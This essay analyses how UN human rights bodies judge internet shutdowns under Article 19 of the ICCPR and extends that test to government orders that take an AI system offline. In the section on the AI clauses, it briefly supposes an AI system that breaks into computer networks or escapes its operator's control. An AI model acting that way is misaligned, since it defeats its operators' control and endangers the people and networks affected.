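# International human rights condemnation of internet shutdowns, and what it implies for orders to take an AI system offline

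## Internet shutdowns and the human rights test for restricting them

An internet shutdown is a measure by or for a government that intentionally disrupts many people's access to, or use of, online communication. Governments have ordered shutdowns during protests, elections and armed conflicts, and some have ordered them to stop cheating in school exams. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports 304 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024 and a higher number in 2025. The UN Human Rights Council has condemned shutdowns since 2016. The legal test behind that condemnation is older than the public internet and covers any government restriction on what people may say, read or hear.

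Egypt's shutdown of January 2011 was the first to draw worldwide attention. As crowds called for President Hosni Mubarak to resign, the government ordered a complete cut on the night of 27 January. The internet went down about half an hour after midnight (Robertson 2011, *The day part of the Internet died*), along with most mobile phone service (Heussner 2011, *How Did Egypt Kill the Internet?*). Egypt then had 80 million people, 23 million of them internet users, according to *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, a reconstruction of the event from network data by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues. Connections came back five days later. The protests had not died down, and Dainotti and colleagues think the cut may even have brought more people onto the streets. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

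### How governments cut people off

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each network's operators announce to neighbouring networks which addresses traffic can reach through theirs, and routers (the machines that pass data along) use these announcements to choose paths. If the operators withdraw the announcements, the rest of the world no longer has a path to those addresses. Egypt went offline in roughly this way. RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* records that Egyptian networks withdrew their announcements on 27 January and restored them on 2 February. A government can also have engineers switch off or unplug the equipment, but that usually means sending people to sites spread over a wide area.

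A second way to cut all traffic is packet filtering, which leaves the routes in place but has network equipment discard the data that arrives. Libya seems to have used both methods in February 2011. Its government first imposed an overnight "Internet curfew", repeated it the next night, and later cut access for nearly four days. Dainotti and colleagues believe that Libya was testing filtering before it moved to the more aggressive withdrawal of routes. Filtering is harder for outsiders to detect because it does not change the public routing record.

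A government may instead order phone companies to turn off mobile data but leave fixed lines on. In a country where most homes have broadband, this is milder than Egypt's measure. But in many countries, people go online almost entirely by phone, and only the affluent can afford a fixed line. A mobile cut there may amount to a complete blackout for most of the population, according to *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR).

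Throttling means slowing connections until they are useless. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, explains in its guide to disruptions that phone companies can do this by moving customers from 3G or 4G to 2G, an older standard with speeds well below one megabit per second. A short text may still get through, but video and live streams will not, and these are often what a government facing protests wants to stop. Users cannot easily tell throttling from ordinary congestion, which makes it easy to deny.

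The last form of shutdown blocks single services, such as one social network or messaging app. Engineers can tamper with the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address, refuse traffic to the service's addresses, or inspect the data itself to recognise which app produced it. Some governments also block virtual private networks, which people use to get around these blocks. Blocking is imprecise because services share addresses and rented computers, so a block on a social network may also disable banking or taxi apps. The Internet Society describes this problem in its policy brief on shutdowns. The harm can also cross borders. When Sudan cut its internet in April 2013, neighbouring Chad lost its connection too, because its traffic ran through Sudan.

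Researchers classify these methods differently. Access Now's *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (2022) lists eight techniques, while the Oxford Internet Institute identifies four types of disruption: internet blackout, network shutdown, platform blockage and internet slowdown. For a legal judgement, the reach of a measure matters more than the technique used. A blanket shutdown cuts all internet access in a country or area, while a targeted shutdown affects only one service, one type of network or a small area. OHCHR finds that governments have been moving from blanket to targeted measures as the tools for them have become available. The Internet Society does not count the blocking of particular sites and content as a shutdown, but OHCHR's definition includes the blocking of services that people need to communicate with one another.

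### Article 19 and its test

UN bodies judge all these measures against Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, a treaty in force since 1976. Article 19(2) gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information and ideas of every sort, "regardless of frontiers", in speech, writing, print or art, or through any other medium they choose. The right therefore belongs to readers and listeners as much as to speakers, and it covers the means of communication as well as the message. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the most detailed official reading of the article, lists protected means ranging from pamphlets and banners to internet-based forms of expression, so a government that cuts an internet cable restricts expression even if no censor has read any messages.

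Article 19(3) permits restrictions on this right only if they meet all of its conditions, which lawyers usually list as four: legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. The International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 24*, a legal analysis of a hypothetical nationwide shutdown, uses the same four.

Legality means that a law must provide for the restriction. The UN Human Rights Committee expects that law to be accessible to the public, to be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and not to give officials unfettered discretion. Custom and religious tradition do not count as law for this purpose. For shutdowns, OHCHR considers a statute probably too vague if it mentions public order or national security without specifying when and how officials may cut connections.

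The restriction must also pursue an aim that Article 19(3) lists:

- respect for the rights or reputations of others;
- the protection of national security;
- the protection of public order (the treaty adds the French term *ordre public*);
- the protection of public health;
- the protection of public morals.

The list of permitted aims in Article 19(3) of the Covenant is closed, so a government may not invoke any other ground, even one that would justify restricting a different right in the same treaty. For example, "public safety" is a permitted aim under Article 21, on peaceful assembly, but not under Article 19(3). A government that cuts communications for the sake of safety therefore has to justify doing so under one of the listed aims, most likely public order, health or the rights of others.

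The remaining two conditions, necessity and proportionality, come from the Committee's reading of the word "necessary" in the treaty. Writers draw the line between them in different places. Under the most practical division, necessity requires that the measure can achieve its aim and that the aim cannot be achieved without a restriction of this kind. Proportionality requires that the measure be the least intrusive one that works and that its harm not outweigh its benefit.

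Two Canadian cases that the UN Human Rights Committee decided against this standard illustrate how necessity works. In the first, the Committee found that a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect another community's language, was not necessary because that language could be protected without restricting expression. In the second, the authorities had moved a teacher who published material hostile to a religious community to a job outside the classroom, to protect children of that faith. The Committee accepted this as necessary.

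An example shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose someone is printing a leaflet that urges readers to burn down a certain shop on Saturday night. The mayor can ban the leaflet or close every printing press in town. Both measures serve a listed aim, since the shopkeeper has rights and arson disturbs public order. If two police officers at the door would keep the shop safe, neither measure is necessary. Neither is necessary if every household already has a copy, because restricting printing would then achieve nothing. But if the leaflets are still at the printer's and the police have nobody to spare, some restriction on printing is necessary, and closing the presses would work at least as well as banning the leaflet.

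The closure fails the proportionality test. The ban stops the leaflet and leaves the town its newspapers, schoolbooks and election posters. The closure takes all of these away without making the shop any safer, so it is not the least intrusive measure that works. If the mayor does not know who is printing the leaflet, and the printer would ignore a ban, closing every press may be the least intrusive measure that works. But he would still have to show that protecting one shop outweighs leaving a whole town without print, and it is hard to see how he could. A blanket internet shutdown faces much the same problem, and OHCHR finds that shutdowns very rarely pass the proportionality test.

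Even the ban on the leaflet would not automatically pass the test. The UN Human Rights Committee says a state may ban a whole publication only if the unlawful content cannot be separated from the rest. Similarly, it says online restrictions should generally concern specific content, and that "generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems" are incompatible with Article 19(3).

The state bears the burden of proof throughout. The government must identify the law it relied on and show, "in specific and individualized fashion", the precise nature of the threat and why the particular measure was necessary and proportionate. This includes showing a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. The Committee does not allow states a "margin of appreciation", which is the benefit of the doubt that some international courts give to a government's own assessment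 of its situation. Because the burden is on the state, a government that offers no justification fails the test, whatever its reasons were. This matters in practice because authorities often give no legal basis for a shutdown and sometimes deny having ordered one.

### Who speaks for the United Nations, and who can bind a state

Four UN bodies or offices appear again and again in the debate on shutdowns, and their names are easy to confuse.

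The Human Rights Council is a political body of 47 states elected by the UN General Assembly. Its resolutions on human rights record what governments were willing to declare together, but do not by themselves oblige any state to act.

The OHCHR is the UN's human rights office. Its permanent staff, led by the High Commissioner, research, advise and report on human rights. The office wrote its 2022 report on internet shutdowns at the Human Rights Council's request, drawing on 80 submissions from states, international organisations and civil society groups. The report's recommendations, including six requirements for any shutdown, are not legally binding.

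A special rapporteur is an independent expert the Council appoints to report on one right or one country. Rapporteurs can be blunter than diplomats, and several have gone further than the OHCHR in condemning shutdowns. Their conclusions are their own and are not binding.

The Human Rights Committee is separate from the Human Rights Council. The states that have joined the ICCPR nominate and elect its 18 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Committee monitors how those states apply the treaty, gives its views on individual complaints, and publishes general comments. McGonagle (2011), in *Human Rights Committee*, calls general comments the leading source of guidance on what the treaty means. A government that departs from a general comment needs to explain why, but the comment itself does not create legal obligations.

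The statements of all four are soft law. They do not bind states, but they guide how governments, lawyers and judges read the binding treaties that states have joined. Regional human rights treaties in Europe, Africa and the Americas add procedures for individuals to bring claims against a state.

Careful organisations sometimes attribute a UN expert's view to the UN itself. The Internet Society, for example, writes that "the United Nations" considers cutting off users disproportionate whatever the justification, and cites a 2011 report by Frank La Rue, who was a special rapporteur. His view deserves weight, but it was not a decision of the UN or its member states.

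### Restriction and derogation

Under the ordinary restrictions discussed so far, the right stays in force and the government must justify its interference. The Covenant also allows derogation, the temporary suspension of some treaty obligations in a public emergency. Under Article 4, the emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the state must officially proclaim it. The state may then depart from its obligations only as far as the situation strictly requires, and without discriminating solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It must immediately inform the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and inform them again when the suspension ends.

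States can never derogate from some rights, including the right to life and the prohibition of torture. Freedom of expression is not one of these, as Media Defence, which provides legal help to journalists, notes in its guide. A state can therefore suspend part of Article 19, although the UN Human Rights Committee holds that it can never suspend the freedom to hold an opinion. Even so, derogation is a weak basis for cutting communications. The Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) treats it as a temporary measure with its own safeguards, whose goal is a return to full respect for the treaty. A government that speaks publicly of an emergency without formally proclaiming it and giving notice of the derogation has not derogated, and must still satisfy Article 19(3) in full.

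The Committee applies that test to any internet-based system for spreading information, and it explicitly includes search engines. Many people now use AI systems over the internet to look things up, translate and write. A government that considers such a system dangerous may issue an AI suspension order, which is an order to take all or part of the system offline, temporarily or permanently. The order would target a machine's behaviour rather than communication among citizens, which was Egypt's target. But users would still lose a means of seeking and receiving information, and the government would have to justify that loss under the same four conditions.

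## What the Human Rights Council's resolutions say and what force they have

The Human Rights Council condemns internet shutdowns in a few sentences that governments have reworked every year or two since 2016. Most of these sentences appear in two series of resolutions. The first, on human rights on the internet, began in 2012, and the Council adopted its sixth resolution in 2024. The second, on freedom of opinion and expression, is older, but the Council adopted nothing substantial in it between 2009 and 2020. Resolutions on disinformation and on human rights defenders (people who work to protect the rights of others) now contain similar sentences.

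Each resolution opens with a preamble, which records concerns and recalls earlier texts. In the numbered operative paragraphs that follow, the Council condemns, requests or commissions something. A condemnation in an operative paragraph is a stronger signal than a statement in the preamble.

The first two internet resolutions do not mention shutdowns. Resolution 20/8 of July 2012 affirmed that the rights people have offline also apply online. Resolution 26/13, the UN Human Rights Council's *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2014), repeated this, expressly citing Article 19 of the ICCPR. It also asked states to address online security concerns in ways consistent with their human rights obligations. Once governments had accepted that Article 19 applies online, they could hardly argue that cutting a connection fell outside the Article 19(3) test.

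| Year | Resolution | New wording | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 20/8 | Offline rights also apply online | Without a vote |
| 2014 | 26/13 | States must respect human rights when they address security online | Without a vote |
| 2016 | 32/13 | Condemns intentional disruption of access to information online "in violation of international human rights law" | Without a vote, after votes on amendments |
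| 2018 | 38/7 | Drops "intentionally"; protects the ability to "seek, receive or impart information" | Without a vote |
| 2020 | 44/12 | Names shutdowns; condemns their use to disrupt access "intentionally and arbitrarily" | Without a vote |
| 2021 | 47/16 | First in the internet series to name shutdowns; commissions the OHCHR report | 43 for, 0 against, 4 abstaining |
| 2024 | 57/29 | Condemns measures that disrupt "meaningful connectivity", including shutdowns | Without a vote |
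| 2025 | Draft 58/L.27/Rev.1 (human rights defenders) | Names throttling and filtering; asks states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Without a vote |
| 2026 | Draft 62/L.9 (disinformation) | Condemns shutdowns as a way of countering disinformation | Without a vote |
| 2026 | Draft 62/L.12/Rev.1 (freedom of expression) | AI applications that cannot comply should be neither developed nor used | Without a vote |

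### Does the Council condemn every shutdown?

ITPro's *UN passes resolution condemning internet shutdowns* (2016) quotes the central sentence of resolution 32/13, in which the Council condemned measures to "intentionally prevent or disrupt" people's access to online information, or its spread, "in violation of international human rights law". The phrase beginning "in violation" could mean that all such measures are violations, or that the Council condemned only those that are.

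The second reading is better, and texts from 2018 support it. Resolution 38/7 moved the phrase forward, so the Council condemned "measures in violation of international human rights law that prevent or disrupt" access. A resolution on peaceful protest from the same session asked states to stop blocking internet users "when in violation of international human rights law". The word "when" would be pointless if blocking were always a violation. Both passages appear in Access Now's *Saving the U.N. "Internet Resolution" from sharks circling in Geneva*, an account of the negotiations.

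Resolution 32/13 therefore does not condemn lawful disruptions. Nor does it say that any disruption is lawful, which depends on the Article 19(3) test. Although the clause condemns only what the law already forbids, it put governments on record that cutting access can violate the Covenant. Campaigners presented the clause as broader than it is. ARTICLE 19's *UNHRC*, a statement by a free-expression organisation named after the article, quoted the sentence without its last seven words and took it to cover shutting down any part of the internet at any time.

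The 2018 text closed one gap by dropping "intentionally", since a government could have claimed under the earlier wording that lost access was only an unintended side effect. The 2020 resolution on freedom of expression, 44/12, restored the word, condemning shutdowns that "intentionally and arbitrarily" disrupt access. ARTICLE 19 (2020) objected to "arbitrarily", arguing that shutdowns are always disproportionate and never justified. The concern is understandable, because a government with a statute and a stated reason will say that its shutdown was not arbitrary.

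The broadest condemnation whose wording can be examined closely is in resolution 57/29, the UN Human Rights Council's *Promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2024). Paragraph 9 keeps the condemnation of measures that violate human rights law, then adds "other measures that prevent or disrupt access to meaningful connectivity, including Internet shutdowns", without requiring that they violate that law. (Meaningful connectivity is access that gives people a safe, accessible and productive experience online at an affordable cost.) Read alone, the added words condemn every shutdown. But the preamble still uses the phrase "intentionally and arbitrarily", and a government could argue that "other measures" covers only unlawful ones. The plain words favour the broad reading, but a state that wanted to keep open the possibility of a lawful shutdown could defend the narrow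 one without much trouble.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies* (2025) asks states to refrain from shutdowns, network restrictions and other measures "aiming to disrupt or prevent" defenders' access to information. It lists blocking, throttling and filtering as examples. The request applies whether or not a measure is lawful, but it seems to cover only measures with that aim, and a government that cuts off a whole province will say that defenders were not its target.

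On 6 July 2026 the Council adopted two resolutions that address shutdowns. The UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026) condemns the intentional use of shutdowns to disrupt access to information, even to counter disinformation. This condemnation no longer includes the qualifier "arbitrarily", but it appears in the preamble. The resolution on freedom of expression seems to go further. *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution Urges Governments to End Use of* (2026), by the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, reports that it unequivocally condemns shutdowns and other measures deliberately designed to disrupt access, including platform blocking and throttling. This is a paraphrase, so the lack of a qualifier is weak evidence that the resolution itself has none. *HRC62 End session statement* (2026), by ILGA, a federation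 of LGBTI organisations, also welcomes new language on "internet shutdowns and restrictions".

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. In it, governments commit to refrain from internet shutdowns. Resolution 57/29 affirmed the Compact three weeks later. The Compact, too, is a political commitment and does not create a treaty obligation.

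### How the texts passed

The Council adopted resolution 32/13 without a vote in 2016, after rejecting two sets of amendments led by Russia and China. One would have deleted the call for a "human rights based approach" to expanding internet access. The other would have removed key references to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and language on free expression taken from the ICCPR. According to ARTICLE 19's lists, 15 of the Council's 47 members voted for the first and 17 for the second. India, Indonesia and South Africa voted for both. As ARTICLE 19 describes them, neither proposal would have changed the clause on disruption. ITPro reported that several of these countries "opposed" the resolution. They did vote to amend it, but they let the whole text pass when the amendments failed.

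Two years later, Egypt, supported by China, South Africa, Poland and Pakistan, questioned whether to keep the agreed wording of the disruption clause or weaken it. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and others strengthened it instead, according to Access Now. The United States, usually a co-author of the resolution, had withdrawn from the Council just as negotiations began. In return for consensus, opponents had the word "censorship", which an earlier draft had criticised, deleted from the text. They also secured a paragraph on the use of communications technology by "terrorists and their supporters", for which Egypt had pushed hard.

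In 2021 the sponsors declined such a trade. China proposed three amendments, two against the "human rights-based approach" and one about the spread of "criminal information". It withdrew all three, then called for a vote on the whole text. Resolution 47/16 passed by 43 votes to none, with four abstentions, as ARTICLE 19's *UN* (2021) records. It condemned both shutdowns and online censorship, as did resolution 57/29, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2024 without a vote.

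The freedom of expression resolutions have passed more easily. The UN Human Rights Council adopted *Freedom of opinion and expression* (2022), resolution 50/15, without a vote, and did the same with its 2024 successor. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026) lists both resolutions of July 2026 as adopted without a vote. Media Rights Agenda calls the freedom of expression text "unanimously adopted", which slightly overstates the agreement, because adoption without a vote means only that no member insisted on one. A state may have disliked a paragraph and stayed silent, or put its disagreement on record without blocking the text.

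### Legal force

Council resolutions are soft law, so a state does not break international law merely by ignoring one. Such a state may well have broken the ICCPR, however, and the resolutions matter mainly as evidence of what the ICCPR requires. ARTICLE 19 fairly calls resolution 32/13 a political commitment based on obligations that states already had. Access Now says such texts can also influence national policymakers and be taken up in other international documents.

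Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means, and of later practice that shows such agreement. Governments that repeatedly accept a resolution linking shutdowns to violations of the Covenant provide some evidence of this kind. Its weight is limited because the Council has only 47 members at a time, and not all of them are parties to the Covenant (China has signed it but never ratified it). The evidence is also limited to the words the states accepted. The 2016 text shows agreement that cutting access can be unlawful, but not that it always is. Repetition makes the evidence stronger, since seats rotate and many different governments have now accepted this language.

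What governments do also counts as practice, and it often contradicts the resolutions. India and Ethiopia were both on the Council in 2016. India voted for both sets of amendments and Ethiopia abstained on both, but neither stopped the final text from passing. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, lists both among the countries where authorities cut access to the internet or social media in the year before July 2021. Turkey was one of the six states that put forward resolution 32/13. ITPro reports that Turkey had blocked social media sites less than a month before the resolution was adopted, after the bombing of Istanbul's main airport.

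Breaches of the rule do not show that it has lapsed. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that when a state acts against a recognised rule but defends itself by invoking an exception within that rule, its defence confirms the rule. The judgment concerned customary law, but the reasoning applies reasonably well here. A government that says its shutdown was a necessary response to a riot is arguing under Article 19(3), even if it argues badly. It would do more damage to the rule by claiming that it was free to disconnect people for any reason.

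The special session on Iran in January 2026 tested whether the consensus would hold when a resolution named a country. The Council expressed deep concern about the nationwide shutdown that Iran's government had imposed on 8 January, and called on it to "immediately fully restore Internet access for all". UN Watch's *The situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records 25 votes in favour, 7 against and 14 abstentions, with one member absent. India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan voted against. Ethiopia, South Africa and Brazil abstained, although Brazil had helped to lead the internet resolutions of 2016 and 2021. The vote is an imperfect measure of opinion on shutdowns, because the resolution also deplored the killing of protesters, addressed executions and extended two investigative mandates, and because some states object to almost any resolution against a single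 country. Still, states that accepted the general condemnation of shutdowns will not necessarily vote to condemn a particular government for imposing one.

The *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), from the think tank Universal Rights Group, argues more generally that sponsors compete for "strong language" and rarely have a plan for turning it into changes inside countries. The record on shutdowns gives this some support. At the opening of that session, ten years after resolution 32/13, the High Commissioner was still warning of internet shutdowns and growing censorship in countries including Uganda, Iran, Russia and Gabon.

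### The clauses on AI systems

The resolutions that condemn shutdowns have also begun to oppose the use of some AI systems. According to Media Rights Agenda's summary, the July 2026 resolution on freedom of expression says AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law should not be developed or used. The summary does not specify who this applies to or who decides that an application cannot comply.

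The disinformation resolution of the same day is more specific. In paragraph 11, the UN Human Rights Council calls on states and, "where applicable", others to refrain from or cease using AI systems that are "impossible to operate" in line with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. The wording closely follows an earlier General Assembly resolution on AI and sustainable development, 78/265 of March 2024.

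"Impossible" is a strict standard. Suppose a police force uses a facial recognition system whose only function is to identify everyone who attends an opposition rally, so that officers can arrest them. No setting makes that lawful, so the clause covers it. Suppose instead that a public chatbot used by millions sometimes gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent. If the company can fix this with a filter, the chatbot is not impossible to operate lawfully. It may still pose an undue risk to people's right to life, but judging whether the risk is undue requires weighing it against the chatbot's benefits, and the resolution does not say how to do that. Switching off the chatbot would also deprive the public of information, which ending the police's use of their system would not.

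The 2025 resolution on human rights defenders has a similar clause, but it covers the transfer of technology as well as its use, and names spyware alongside AI applications. It also asks states to hold off "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place, which fits a temporary suspension better than a permanent ban. The risky uses of AI it lists include tracking, profiling, facial recognition, the scoring of individuals and the generation of realistic fake images. The AI passages of the 2026 disinformation resolution deal mostly with false or manipulated content. Governments evidently had these uses in mind and may not have considered an AI system that breaks into computer networks or escapes its operator's control, though the words "undue risks" are broad enough to cover one.

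The clauses on shutdowns and on AI don't conflict because they regulate different things. The shutdown clause concerns what governments do to people's access to information, while the AI clause concerns whether a particular system should be in use at all and is addressed primarily to states as users of AI. A government that orders a private company to suspend an AI system could cite the AI clause to show that other states share its concern, but not as legal authority, since a non-binding request gives officials no powers. The clause also leaves the ordinary test in place. The freedom of expression resolution, as Media Rights Agenda quotes it, requires measures for national security, public order and public health to respect "lawfulness, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality".

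The Council has asked OHCHR to study new threats to freedom of expression, including the misuse of AI, and to report at its 67th session. That session should fall in early 2028 if the Council keeps to three regular sessions a year. According to UN Geneva, the study will also examine the effects of laws that governments adopt in response to those threats.

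## Whether any shutdown can be lawful: the UN experts and the 2022 report

The Human Rights Council's resolutions do not settle whether a government could ever shut down the internet lawfully. Several UN special rapporteurs have concluded that it could not. OHCHR's 2022 report also rejects every blanket shutdown, but it accepts that some targeted ones may be lawful in narrow circumstances. The disagreement matters to a government responding in good faith to a real danger, because in the rapporteurs' view its reasons could not make a shutdown lawful.

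### The rapporteurs who reject every shutdown

In 2011, Frank La Rue, then special rapporteur on freedom of expression, found it disproportionate to cut users off from the internet "regardless of the justification provided", as quoted by the broadcaster GMA Network. Inforrm's *Freedom of expression and the internet* (2011), a post on a media law blog, adds that he considered this a violation of Article 19.

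La Rue's conclusion concerns only the loss of all access. In his report to the UN Human Rights Council, he distinguished measures that block particular content from those that cut people off entirely, such as central "on/off" control over a country's traffic and laws like France's, which could disconnect people who repeatedly infringed copyright. UN Geneva (2011) quotes him as accepting lesser restrictions in "a few, very exceptional, and limited circumstances", provided the law is clear and the government proves that they are necessary and the least intrusive means available. A government that blocked one messaging app would have had to meet that standard.

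La Rue's successor, David Kaye, considered a wider range of measures in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2017), counting as shutdowns both total outages and the blocking or throttling of mobile service, websites, social media and messaging apps. He writes that shutdowns "invariably fail to meet the standard of necessity", because a government must show that a shutdown would achieve its purpose, and shutdowns often put that purpose at risk. For example, during disturbances in London in 2011, the authorities used social media to identify perpetrators and spread accurate information. Police in Kashmir reported that mobile phones helped them find people trapped during terrorist attacks.

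These examples show that a working network can help the police, but not that cutting one never does, so Kaye has good support for "often" but not for "invariably". He is more cautious about proportionality, calling shutdowns "generally disproportionate". His definition covers only disruptions "in violation of human rights law", a phrase from the Council's 2016 resolution. This makes a lawful shutdown impossible by definition, so the definition doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a particular order would be lawful. The International Cyber Law Toolkit relies on Kaye's necessity sentence in its analysis of a hypothetical national shutdown, but also on the facts of that scenario, in which the government apparently aimed to keep the protesters from receiving outside support.

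Clément Voule, special rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and association, told the UN Human Rights Council in 2019 that shutdowns "cannot be justified in any circumstances". His reasons were more qualified, since he wrote that shutdown orders lack a legal basis "in most cases" and that shutdowns are "generally ineffective". Neither claim rules out an unusual order that has a sound legal basis and works.

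Two years later, Voule (2021) devoted a whole report, *Ending Internet shutdowns*, to the subject. It again counts throttling and the blocking of single apps as shutdowns, and finds that shutdowns fail every condition for restricting peaceful assembly. Voule calls them "disproportionate by default". Although "by default" could allow exceptions, he almost certainly wants a complete ban, because he also asks states to prohibit shutdowns by law and punish them.

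Voule accepts that some governments may have cut networks because they mistakenly believed this would help with a particular public order problem. He recommends mediation and negotiation with protesters instead. That is sensible advice for demonstrations, which, along with elections, make up most of his cases. It is less helpful to a government facing a threat that has no organiser to negotiate with.

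Irene Khan, who succeeded Kaye, addressed shutdowns in her 2021 report on disinformation. OHCHR cites her, along with La Rue and Kaye, for the view that shutdowns cannot be justified under Article 19(3). It also cites her report for the point that the uncertainty and concern created by a shutdown may spread disinformation and hate speech. This is a good argument against a shutdown that leaves a town with only rumour, but a weaker one against blocking one app while newspapers, broadcasters and other websites remain available.

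In her final report, dated 11 June 2026, Khan warned that governments were using national security laws and internet restrictions in ways that may limit lawful expression, and stressed that restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*. UN Geneva (2026) reports that she also criticised unnamed states for using digital tools to suppress dissent.

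### The Human Rights Committee and the regional bodies

The Human Rights Committee, whose reading of the Covenant carries more weight than a rapporteur's, also used absolute language when it objected to "generic bans" in General Comment 34, but that objection does not mention shutdowns by name. An order that suspends one named service for two days is not obviously a generic ban.

General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, is more direct. Voule quotes the Committee as saying that states "must not block or hinder internet connectivity in relation to peaceful assemblies". The Committee applies the same rule to "geo-targeted or technology-specific interference", so a government cannot avoid it by cutting off only one square or one app. The paragraph contains no exception, but it covers only peaceful assemblies, and a government will say that a riot or a bomb threat is not one. Voule worked with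 the Committee while it was drafting the comment, specifically to secure clear standards on shutdowns, so the two sources are not fully independent.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the continent's main human rights treaty, the African Charter, goes further still. Under principle 38(2) of its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression, states "shall not engage in or condone any disruption of access" to the internet for the whole population or for segments of the public. Principle 38(1), which covers the removal, blocking and filtering of content, allows interference that is justifiable under international human rights law. Principle 38(2) has no such exception, which suggests that the Commission meant to treat disruptions of access more strictly. In a 2024 resolution, the Commission called on states not to shut down the internet before, during or after elections.

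European bodies have been more willing to accept that some restrictions can be lawful. According to Voule, the Council of Europe's ministers recommended that states recognise disconnection as disproportionate "as a general rule". The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that exceptional circumstances may justify blocking illegal content, if the block strictly targets that content. OHCHR records that the Court found a violation where a block on an illegal website also disabled a lawful one.

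### OHCHR's answer in 2022

For its 2022 report, OHCHR held online consultations and invited written submissions. It took most of its figures from KeepItOn, a coalition of organisations that records shutdowns and campaigns against them. This was probably the best record available, but it left the office with much fuller evidence of the harm shutdowns do than of the dangers governments believed they were averting.

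Before the 2022 report, the High Commissioner had already said that shutdowns "contravene international law". Her statement appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights*, which reproduces extracts from an earlier report on technology and protest. The 2022 report distinguishes between kinds of shutdown.

In paragraph 13, OHCHR states that blanket shutdowns can never be justified. Other disruptions of networks and communications are also likely to have indiscriminate effects, which would make them disproportionate. A targeted shutdown of an internet-based communications service may be justifiable, but only in the most exceptional circumstances, as a last resort, when it is necessary for an aim listed in Article 19(3) and no other means would be effective.

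The range of shutdowns that could be lawful is therefore narrower than the contrast between "blanket" and "targeted" suggests. A block on one messaging service could be lawful. It is less clear that a cut to all mobile data in a district could be, although OHCHR says only that such measures are "likely" to be disproportionate. Even a block on one service may be unlawful, because some platforms are so widely used that banning them can do almost as much damage as a blanket shutdown. An order to take one AI system offline is more like a block on a single service than like Egypt's shutdown.

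Paragraph 67 sets out six requirements for any state that is considering a shutdown:

1. A clear law that the public can read must authorise the shutdown.
2. The shutdown must be necessary for an aim that human rights law recognises.
3. It must be proportionate to that aim and the least intrusive way of achieving it, with its duration, area and effect on networks and services kept as small as possible.
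4. A court or another independent body must approve it beforehand, so that political or commercial interests do not influence the decision.
5. The government must tell the public and the companies that provide the service in advance, explaining the legal basis, the scope and the duration.
6. People whose rights it affects must have a real means of redress, including independent courts that act promptly and can declare the shutdown unlawful even after it has ended.

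The requirements of clear law, legitimate aim and proportionality restate the Article 19(3) test. The redress requirement comes from Article 2(3) of the Covenant, which obliges states to provide an effective remedy when they violate someone's rights. Prior authorisation and advance notice are OHCHR's recommendations and do not appear in Article 19, though a state that ignores them will find it harder to show that its order was not arbitrary.

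### Can one document forbid shutdowns and regulate them?

In paragraph 66, just before listing these conditions, OHCHR tells states to refrain from "the full range of Internet shutdowns". But in paragraph 63 it accepts that human rights law does not entirely rule out state restrictions on communications. A government seeking permission for a shutdown and a campaigner opposing it could therefore both quote the report.

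Most of the tension disappears if paragraph 66 is read as advice and paragraph 67 as a fallback. A health service can urge people not to inject drugs and still give clean needles to those who do, without approving of it. Similarly, OHCHR can ask governments not to order shutdowns and still ask those that do to go to a judge first.

Paragraph 63 is also compatible with a complete ban on shutdowns, because it refers to restrictions on communications in general, which include removing a single unlawful post. OHCHR's actual concession to governments is in paragraph 13, where it accepts that a targeted shutdown may be "proportionate and justifiable".

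The six requirements in paragraph 67 also do not offer a way to legalise a blanket shutdown. OHCHR rules out blanket shutdowns in paragraphs 13 and 66, with no exception for a government that obtains a court order, publishes a notice and allows appeals.

### The grounds for presuming that a shutdown is disproportionate

"Presumptively disproportionate" fairly summarizes OHCHR's position on targeted shutdowns. The state already has to justify any restriction on expression, and the presumption means that it must do so against a long record of shutdowns that failed the test. The phrase is too weak for blanket shutdowns, because a presumption can be rebutted and OHCHR accepts no rebuttal. It is too weak for Voule's position as well. The phrase is also slightly misleading about the reasons for these positions, since only some of those reasons concern proportionality.

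The most important reason is that shutdowns are indiscriminate, since one aimed at a few people disconnects everyone around them. Kaye reports that before Pakistan's National Day Parade in 2015, the authorities allegedly cut mobile networks at the parade site and in surrounding areas where nobody expected a threat. When the Pope visited the Philippines that year, a shutdown ordered for safety affected areas well beyond his route. Both cases suggest carelessness about boundaries, but a government that drew them better would still disconnect people who have done nothing wrong.

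Shutdowns also endanger life. OHCHR notes that people cannot warn one another of danger or call for vital services, and that hospitals cannot reach their doctors in an emergency. A government that justifies a shutdown on safety grounds therefore has to count the people the shutdown puts at risk, but governments seldom appear to do so.

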